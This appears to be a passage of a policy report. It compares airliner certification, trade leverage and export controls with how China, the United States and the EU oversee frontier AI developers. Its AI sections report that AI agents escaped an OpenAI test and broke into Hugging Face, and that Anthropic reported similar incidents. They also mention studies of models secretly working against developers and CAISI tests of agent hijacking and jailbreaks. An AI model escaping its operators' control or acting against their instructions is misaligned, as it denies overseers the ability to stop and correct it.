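Malaysia Airlines is a better example of what an established airline wants. Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of its parent group, told Chen that Western certification was the "preferred milestone" before the group considered the jet. He was confident that EASA would eventually approve the C919 and hoped that the FAA would too. But he expected opportunities in 2035 or later, so even an early European certificate might not bring an order soon.

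Foong said that Malaysia and the countries the airline flies to both had to accept the certification. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention would normally oblige other countries to recognise Malaysia's certificate of airworthiness, but an airline can't rely on that when planning its routes, because a destination might question whether the Chinese certification met the minimum standards. Foong noted that many countries rely on the assessments of EASA and the FAA.

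AviTrader reports that most international airlines require approval from EASA or the FAA before they consider a new type. Guillermet has an interest in saying that European approval is commercially valuable, but the airlines' behaviour supports him. According to Wu, the Gulf airlines saw the C919 fly at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025 and kept ordering from Airbus and Boeing. They may also have preferred those jets because of fuel consumption, maintenance networks or the manufacturers' ability to deliver.

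Lessors have another reason to want a Western certificate. A leasing company buys an airliner, rents it to one airline for some years, and then has to rent or sell it to another. The aircraft's residual value is the price the lessor can expect for it at the end of a lease. If only a few countries accept the C919, the lessor has fewer places to send a returned aircraft, so it has to charge a higher rent or take a greater risk. Wu writes that international lessors will need confidence in the jet's residual value, and European certification would help by widening the market.

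Chinese lessors can take this risk for political or strategic reasons, as they may have done with the C909 in Southeast Asia. Their help could let COMAC place some C919s abroad before EASA decides whether to validate the aircraft. But this would do little to reassure a foreign lessor, which would still have to consider who would take the aircraft next.

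## Export licences and certificates used as trade leverage

A government can keep an airliner out of service without finding anything wrong with it. A trade ministry may withhold parts that the manufacturer needs, or a government may withdraw its recognition of another state's certificates, or threaten to, for political reasons. From outside, these actions are easy to confuse with a regulator's refusal to certify a design because the evidence doesn't show that it is safe.

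No regulator is known to have refused to certify the C919. A shortage of engines has done COMAC more immediate harm than the wait for a European certificate, and the American officials who license the engine exports do not assess aircraft safety.

### The LEAP-1C and the suspension of 2025

CFM International, the joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran, needs an export licence from the US Department of Commerce to deliver the C919's LEAP-1C engine to COMAC. The department has at times stopped these exports, even though the FAA has certified the engine as safe.

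The US Commerce Department first suspended some licences for sales to COMAC in late May 2025. *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the department did this because China had restricted exports of critical minerals. The department told Reuters that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China, and that in some cases it had suspended existing licences or added licence requirements during the review. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the suspension also covered GE's engines for the C909, and components from Honeywell and Collins Aerospace were held up too.

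The United States lifted the suspension in early July, after the two governments reached an agreement in London on rare earths, according to the German trade-press article *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac*. COMAC did not have to change the aircraft for engine deliveries to resume.

In *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing*, Liu (2026) argues that the suspension had already done its damage by the time it ended. COMAC had planned to deliver 75 C919s in 2025, later cut the target to 25, and delivered 15. It would probably have missed the original target anyway, because the suspension lasted only five or six weeks and the target was more than six times the 12 jets delivered in 2024. The suspension is a better explanation for why COMAC also missed the lower target.

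Some American politicians want tighter controls for military reasons. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objecting to a joint venture between Safran and a COMAC subsidiary that makes electrical wiring for the C919. The Commerce Department had listed the subsidiary as a military end user in December 2020. An export restriction can therefore serve trade policy, defence policy or both, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

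### The licensing slowdown and the gap in deliveries

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing jets. The aviation analyst Li Hanming said that Beijing, angry about the previous year's embargo, had made a stable supply of key aircraft parts a condition of the order. He thought this was why the two presidents had not reached a larger deal on engines. 聯合新聞網 reported that the purchase had still not gone through by early October.

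Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had slowed export licensing for aircraft parts bound for China in the preceding weeks. Its sources, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*, said the US government wanted to use China's dependence on American suppliers in trade talks. Officials were also considering a rule that would make it easier to restrict landing gear and other parts, and a draft also covered hydraulic fluid. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately comment.

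One source said the department was limiting the number of parts licensed for COMAC to stop the company from stockpiling. This makes sense as a bargaining tactic, because a manufacturer with a year's supply of parts would have little to fear from another suspension. If Washington simply wanted to stop the C919, it could refuse the licences altogether.

In October it was not clear whether the new limits covered engines. The following month, a source told the South China Morning Post that COMAC had to ask the American government to approve engines one at a time. Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao*, which retells the story, reports that China Eastern Airlines received a C919 on 26 November, COMAC's first delivery of the model in almost two months. Finished airframes without engines were accumulating outside the factory in Shanghai.

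COMAC had aimed to deliver 28 C919s in 2026, but a source familiar with its production plans expected only about 15. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919* reports 12 deliveries so far that year, which matches the fleet's growth from 32 aircraft to 44. Even 15 may be optimistic, because reaching it would require three more deliveries in December, and the source mentioned only "at least one" for China Eastern.

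The source also said that COMAC's own production was not delayed. The source is close to the company and so has a reason to blame Washington, and there are other explanations. According to *Китай заключил рекордные контракты на поставку двигателей GE*, the South China Morning Post also mentioned late suppliers, labour problems and difficulty increasing output at new facilities. Li thinks GE is reluctant to supply COMAC because it can sell engines to Airbus and Boeing at higher prices and with less effort.

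GE was still doing a lot of business in China. On 6 November it announced agreements worth more than $12.9 billion, including 202 LEAP engines for China Eastern's new Airbus jets and 14 spare engines of three types, one of which was the LEAP-1C. The parked airframes are good evidence that COMAC lacks engines, but they don't show how much of the shortage comes from export licensing and how much from competition for GE's output.

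### When the Chinese engine might replace it

The state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China is developing the CJ-1000A engine for the C919 and originally aimed to have it in service by 2020. A source in the CAAC's aircraft certification organisation now expects the engine certificate in 2027 or 2028, with test flights on the C919 to follow. Analysts expect airline service in 2028 to 2030 at the earliest, according to *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet*. Li's estimate, as reported by Liu, is at the late end of this range. Li allows up to two years for the engine certificate and perhaps another two for testing and reviewing the engine on the aircraft.

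The CAAC must first certify the engine. The manufacturer has to show that it works safely at high altitude and in ice, and that it can withstand taking in water and birds. The manufacturer has completed most of the required tests, many of them on the ground or in a chamber that simulates high altitude. The CAAC source told the South China Morning Post that the engine would then have to fly reliably, first on a Y-20 military transport and then on the C919.

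An engine certificate doesn't show that the engine and the airframe work safely together. A different engine changes the loads on the aircraft and the airflow over its wing, so the CAAC treats it as a major design change. The 737 MAX, whose larger engines led Boeing to add MCAS, shows what can go wrong. 于 notes that the CAAC must also check that the engine factory can build every engine to the approved design.

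One of the engine's targets is to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, which would be impressive for a first airliner engine. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' base in Zhuhai, said the engine was meant to secure China's own supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace imported engines completely.

American export controls may also make the CAAC's job harder. The longer China goes without enough LEAP engines, the more reason it has to want the CJ-1000A certified quickly. In October 2026 the head of the CAAC, Song Zhiyong, visited COMAC's headquarters, heard a report on its production plans and promised the company comprehensive support. The CAAC must also decide whether the CJ-1000A is safe. It shows no sign yet of hurrying. The engine is years late, and Liu writes that officials are said to be extremely cautious about certifying it.

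Replacing the C919's LEAP-1C engine with the Chinese CJ-1000A could hurt COMAC abroad. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* notes that domestic systems may give China more control but make it harder to win confidence in other countries. The LEAP-1C already has Western certificates, and airlines around the world know how to maintain its engine family. A C919 with the CJ-1000A would have neither advantage at first. The change would protect COMAC from US export restrictions but make the jet more dependent on the CAAC's judgement.

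### Airbus deliveries and the C919's certificate

China has reportedly used approvals as leverage too. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Chinese authorities had tried to push EASA to work faster on the C919 by delaying authorisations Airbus needed to deliver aircraft in China. The delay affected about 20 aircraft, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La Chine aurait retardé des livraisons d’Airbus pour accélérer la certification* (2026). Airbus had confirmed that late authorisations played a minor, temporary part in its lower first-quarter deliveries, but Bloomberg is the only source for the motive.

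If the report is right, it is hard to tell what the pressure achieved. EASA still said that certification could take three to five years, not much less than Guillermet had estimated a year earlier. But Le Journal de l'Aviation dates the start of EASA's evaluation flights to early 2026, about when the Airbus deliveries were late. HK01, however, had reported a flight by two EASA pilots the previous November. Chen reported that the pilots were finishing their flights by July. The timing alone doesn't show whether China's pressure sped up the flights.

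Unlike an American export restriction, this kind of pressure targets the technical decision itself. Withholding an engine can delay a C919 without changing what anyone believes about its safety. But if a regulator certifies an aircraft early to get a rival manufacturer's deliveries released, the certificate is misleading.

### Trump's threat against Canadian aircraft

On 29 January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify four business jets from the American company Gulfstream. He wrote on social media that the United States was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft.

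Taken literally, the announcement would have badly hurt American airlines, which fly hundreds of Canadian-built regional jets. A White House official soon said that it did not apply to aircraft already in operation. Trump had not alleged any fault in the Canadian aircraft, and a Canadian decision about Gulfstream could not have affected the safety of Bombardier jets.

Canada may have had a technical reason to wait. The FAA had certified the Gulfstreams, but it had reportedly given Gulfstream extra time to meet a requirement on ice in the fuel system of the newest models. A second regulator can reasonably decide not to grant the same exemption. It can also be slow because it has few staff or wants to protect a domestic manufacturer, and Canada's Bombardier competes directly with Gulfstream.

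American aviation law gives the power to suspend or revoke type certificates to the FAA's administrator, not the president. The administrator must find that air safety and the public interest require it, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. The president appoints the administrator and can put pressure on him, but an order based on the Gulfstream dispute would have been hard to defend as a safety measure. For Canadian-registered aircraft, the United States would also have had to justify the order under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention.

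The FAA is not known to have withdrawn any Canadian certificate as a result of the threat, which suggests the legal limits, or the cost to American airlines, were enough to prevent a withdrawal. The threat may still have damaged Canada's credibility as a certifier somewhat. If a regulator approves an aircraft after a threat like this, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was satisfied with the evidence or gave in.

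### Russian certificates after 2022

The European Union went further with Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it banned the supply of aircraft, parts and related technical assistance to Russia. In March EASA suspended its certificates for Russian designs, including the Sukhoi Superjet 100, a regional jet it had certified in 2012. EASA also stopped validating the MC-21, a Russian airliner about the same size as the C919.

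EASA had found no new fault in the Superjet, but the suspension had some connection to safety. Sanctions interrupted much of the cooperation with Russia that EASA needed while the type was in service, so the design, which had been acceptable in February, became harder to oversee in March.

Another European decision had a more direct safety basis. Russia had put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without their owners' consent, and Russian airlines were flying them without valid certificates of airworthiness. In April 2022 the EU therefore banned 21 Russian airlines from its airspace. The EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, insisted that the ban was not another sanction. Sanctions already barred Russian airlines, so the safety ban changed little at first, but ending the war would not by itself resolve the safety problem.

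Russia now certifies its airliners without European validation. Its regulator approved a version of the MC-21 with Russian PD-14 engines at the end of 2022. Russia also had to replace the Superjet's engine, which Safran had developed with a Russian partner, and many other Western parts in both aircraft. Each major replacement needed new tests and approvals, and deliveries fell years behind schedule.

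China could face the same technical work as Russia if it lost access to Western parts, but its position is much better because COMAC can still buy some LEAP engines and EASA still examines the C919. Russia's regulator might be doing careful work on the MC-21, but no European regulator is checking that work. A C919 with Chinese engines would also lack a European check until EASA had reviewed the change.

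### What a refusal still tells outsiders

A refusal to certify an aircraft is useful evidence of a safety problem only if regulators rarely refuse sound designs. Suppose a regulator refuses 90 percent of designs with a serious flaw and 5 percent of sound ones, so that a refusal is 18 times as likely for a flawed design as for a sound one. Now suppose that governments block a quarter of all designs for political reasons, regardless of quality. If the regulator's decisions on the rest stay the same, the refusal rates rise to about 93 and 29 percent, and a refusal is only about three times as likely for a flawed design as for a sound one.

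These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly political refusals can make a refusal weaker evidence of a technical problem. Approvals need not lose value in the same way. If politics only blocks aircraft, those that pass have still met the regulator's technical standard, so a European certificate for the C919 would be fairly convincing even if the EU had political reasons to withhold it. Pressure to approve makes a certificate less convincing, because an aircraft might pass without meeting that standard. If China did delay Airbus aircraft to speed up EASA's review, it risked reducing the value of the certificate it wanted.

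One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would end the restriction.

| Action | Who took it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a European certificate from the C919 so far | EASA | Completing the review and resolving the technical issues |
| Suspending engine licences in 2025 | US Commerce Department | A deal on rare earths, as it turned out |
| Delaying Airbus deliveries, reportedly | Chinese authorities | Faster European work on the C919 |
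| Threatening Canadian certificates | President Trump | Canadian approval of the Gulfstream jets |
| Suspending certificates for Russian designs | EASA, after EU sanctions | An end to the sanctions and renewed technical oversight |
| Banning 21 Russian airlines on safety grounds | European Union | Evidence of proper Russian safety oversight |

The test doesn't work if a government hides its motive behind technical questions, because it could keep asking for more evidence without ever saying what it really wants. Some people suspect China did this when it was slow to return the 737 MAX to service, and some in China suspect EASA of doing it with the C919. To judge, an outsider would need to see the list of open issues, which regulators normally keep confidential.

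Regulators still appear to have mostly kept their technical work separate from trade disputes. The Commerce Department suspended export licences for the C919's LEAP-1C engines, but the FAA is not known to have questioned the engine's certificate in support. EASA had pilots flying the C919 in the months when China was reportedly delaying Airbus jets, and it still said that certification could take years. Even in the Canadian dispute, the president made the threat, and the FAA does not appear to have carried it out.

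The Russian case shows the limit of this separation. EASA's engineers could not continue a normal validation once EU law had cut off cooperation with the manufacturer. The EU was at least open about why it imposed the sanctions, so nobody had to read the Superjet's suspension as a new judgement about its design. A regulator that gives a false safety reason for a political decision does more lasting harm, because airlines and other regulators may then doubt its next warning about a real fault.

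## How China, the United States and the European Union oversee their own AI developers

Governments have the same conflict of interest over AI developers as over aircraft manufacturers, because they want the products to be safe but also want their own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. China registers AI services before the public can use them. The United States tests models if the developer agrees. The European Union can investigate and fine developers but does not approve their models in advance.

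A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The gravest risks from such models are severe misuse, such as using one to help make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot easily stop it. The best-known loss of control happened in July 2026, when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at the American company OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. Anthropic, another American developer, has reported similar incidents.

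### China's registration of public AI services

China's interim rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) took effect in August 2023. They require services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to be assessed and registered, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises internet censorship, administers the rules.

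The developer first assesses its own service or hires an outside assessor, then sends the assessment report, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the cyberspace regulator's local office. The local office checks the documents, tries out the service and passes the application to the national office. After registering the service, the national office adds it to a public list with a number that the operator must display. A company that only builds an app on someone else's registered model follows a simpler procedure with the local office.

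By 31 October 2026, CAC had registered 1,245 services and its local offices had registered 955 apps (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). CAC added 133 of the services in September and October, more than two a day. Many offices share the work, but at this pace each service can get only a small fraction of the attention that a regulator gives an airliner.

The test criteria come from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and a national standard based on it that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight are kinds of political or otherwise illegal content, such as inciting subversion of the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of sampled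 answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help someone make a weapon or to escape its operators' control. A registration is therefore good evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, but little evidence of what the underlying model could do for an attacker. The regulator's known penalties also mostly concern content. In 2026 it sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

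The regulator can keep a service from the Chinese public by not registering it. But the interim rules do not apply to a model that a company is still developing or uses only internally. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, the model might never have been registered.

The regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it is not independent of the government. This lack of independence probably matters less for the content tests, because the Party wants to control information at least as much as it wants AI companies to succeed. It would matter more if the regulator had to hold back a leading Chinese model over a dangerous capability. Unlike COMAC, most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, but the government has made AI a national priority.

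### China's newer rules on agents and loss of control

China's work on severe risks is more recent, and most of it is not binding. In September 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published an AI safety framework under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework included the possibility that future AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second edition, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

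TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself. An annex on managing the risks of agents would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a human approve high-risk actions, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. The framework's idea of safety is broader than the usual Western one, and its list of risks includes both threats to state ideology and foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies.

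Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of law, told state television that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). TC260 states in the framework that promoting AI innovation and development is the first priority.

In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

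A mandatory standard would be the closest Chinese equivalent of an airworthiness requirement for agents, but its value will depend on how precisely it defines a pass and who does the testing. In November the government said it was also planning safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written news summary. The summary gives no text or date for these standards.

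The Chinese government has already named some dangerous capabilities, though in a draft on exports. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Other frontier models would need an export licence if they met any one of three conditions:

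- They have at least two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.
- Their training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- They rank in the top ten on a leaderboard for qualities such as intelligence or usage.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the ministries gave the public a month to comment, but companies had to start registering such exports at once. The commerce ministry said the controls would help keep AI safe and under human control. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, they would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. That is a large concession, since many leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. The draft also wouldn't stop a company from running a model considered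 too dangerous to export inside China.

### Voluntary federal testing in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. Developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop them from releasing a model. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

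CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. It has no permanent director. The government fired one within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why.

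Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Both may be right, but a more influential CAISI would not necessarily be more independent. The White House is open about its interest in the developers' success, since it says it wants to ensure continued American leadership in AI.

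The federal government's written requirements are also hard to judge. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). By 10 September it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell what a passing result would mean without seeing the framework, though there may be good reasons to keep individual test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them.

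CAISI has continued its technical work. In October, it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

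The same month, the company Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This is useful evidence about severe misuse, of a kind that China's registration tests do not produce, but no developer has to change a model because of the result.

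### The White House accord and the evaluators inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who spoke of "tremendous self-policing". The companies agreed to have outsiders assess their safety controls. By November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies had done this.

OpenAI has begun to carry out its part, choosing four outside organisations in November to work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see training data, source code and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind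 of training by trial and error.

That is much better access than outsiders usually get, and probably the closest anyone outside OpenAI will come to examining its models before release. The evaluators are also more independent than the Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf, because they do not work for the developer. But the FAA could take a decision back from Boeing or refuse the certificate. No regulator backs OpenAI's evaluators, and OpenAI can limit their access or end the arrangement.

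### State laws and the Illinois audit

The binding American rules specific to frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, a small sum for the largest developers. The law does not require developers to get the state's approval for their models.

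Illinois will also require developers to undergo audits from 2028. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. If the law only requires the company to publish this promise, outsiders have to trust that it ran the tests. An auditor can ask for the records and may find that the company skipped a test or ignored a bad result.

The audit is only as strong as the standard the auditor applies, and a developer that wrote its own standard could pass by promising little. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason to be lenient. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the EU's approval of a manufacturer's design organisation, which depends on the company's procedures and does not replace the type certificate for each design. A duty to be audited also does not by itself require a developer to get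 permission before releasing a model.

US states can also sue AI developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, as the investigations of Boeing did, but usually after the harm has happened. State officials are less responsible than the White House for competing with China, but California is not impartial, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

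### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU has the strongest binding rules of the three on severe risks. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Providers that place these models on the EU market, including providers based elsewhere, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Publishing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)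 notes. Following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

Providers mostly examine their own models. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible European commissioner, says that providers of very capable models must use outside experts. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if they are not sufficient, carry out its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

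The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

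It is less clear how early the Commission can act. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission may well know about a model before its release, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold. But the provider doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval.

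The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it asked some of the most advanced developers about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Some requests went to Chinese companies. In October it turned to the agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews described as the rules' first enforcement test in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

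Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because the models were still in testing. The Commission official replied that the Act applies if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court rejected this interpretation, the EU would have little power over models in testing, which is when the best-known loss of control occurred.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described formal investigations as a possible later step, although several news reports had already said that one was under way. EASA also learns of some faults only after an aircraft enters service, but it examines the design first.

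### Mistral and the Commission's independence

Most frontier developers the Commission oversees are foreign, so its treatment of them does not show whether it would be strict with a European one. Mistral, a French developer, is the closest the EU has to a national champion in general-purpose AI. The Commission has the same powers over Mistral as over OpenAI, and both companies have signed the Code of Practice.

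The Commission is not known to have restricted or fined Mistral. It has kept the names of most recipients of its August requests confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral received one. There has been so little enforcement so far that the lack of a penalty is not evidence of favouritism.

The French government can't give orders to the AI Office or to EASA. But unlike EASA, the AI Office is part of the Commission, whose job includes promoting European industry. During the 2023 negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly because they feared for start-ups such as Mistral, but the EU adopted binding rules anyway. In July 2026 it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but this did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

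### Is any of this a type certificate?

The table compares the three systems with the certification of an airliner. The entries on independence are judgements.

| | Airliner type certificate | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Regulator, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Developer or a hired assessor, then the cyberspace regulator | CAISI or outside evaluators, if the developer agrees | Developer and outside experts, then the AI Office if it chooses |
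| When | Before passenger service | Before public release in China | Before or after release, by agreement | No approval before release; the AI Office mostly acts afterwards |
| Written requirement | Detailed design standards | Mainly content standards | Voluntary federal guidance; state laws on disclosure | Binding duties to test for and reduce severe risks |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, for public services | None for CAISI | Can restrict a model on the EU market, but has no approval to withhold |
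| Independence | Varies by country | Low, though the Party has its own reasons to be strict on content | Low if CAISI's staff report to the White House | Higher, but the Commission also promotes European industry |

China, the United States and the European Union do not issue type certificates for frontier models. China's registration is closest in form, because a government office must approve a service before the public can use it and publishes a list of approved services. But the office judges services mostly on their content and does not determine whether the underlying model is safe.

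Registration also seems to involve less oversight of changes than a type certificate, whose holder needs approval for every change. In September and October the cyberspace regulator recorded a change to only one of more than a thousand existing registrations. Developers update their models much more often than that, so the regulator presumably does not record most updates.

The EU comes closer in substance, since its rules deal with severe misuse and loss of control. But the Commission never declares that a model complies. If a model is on sale in the EU, the AI Office may have examined it carefully or not at all.

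Even a regulator with the power to refuse a model would lack much of what makes a type certificate useful, above all an agreed way to prove that a model meets each requirement. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. He said older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

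## AI models tested by foreign governments

In AI, the closest equivalent to validating a foreign airliner is a government test of a foreign model. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, tests both American and Chinese models. So does the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government created in 2023. Neither body can stop a developer from releasing a model.

How closely a foreign government can examine a model depends mainly on whether the developer has published the model's parameters, also called weights. If the weights are published, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the most capable American ones are closed, so a tester can use them only on the developer's terms.

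### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes a comparison with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

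The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.

DeepSeek's models did much worse than the American models on security. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those based on the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

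CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That comparison tests political content, as does much of China's registration test, though the two governments want opposite answers.

These results are easy to doubt because of who produced them. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which suspended engine licences for the C919. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the word "adversary". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST calls the centre a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. COMAC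 would have good reason to distrust EASA if the EU had told the agency to advance European leadership in aircraft.

A tester's bad motive could influence which models and tasks it chooses, even though the motive doesn't make the results wrong. CAISI's later evaluations are better evidence of whether this happened.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the month of its release. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, that summer.

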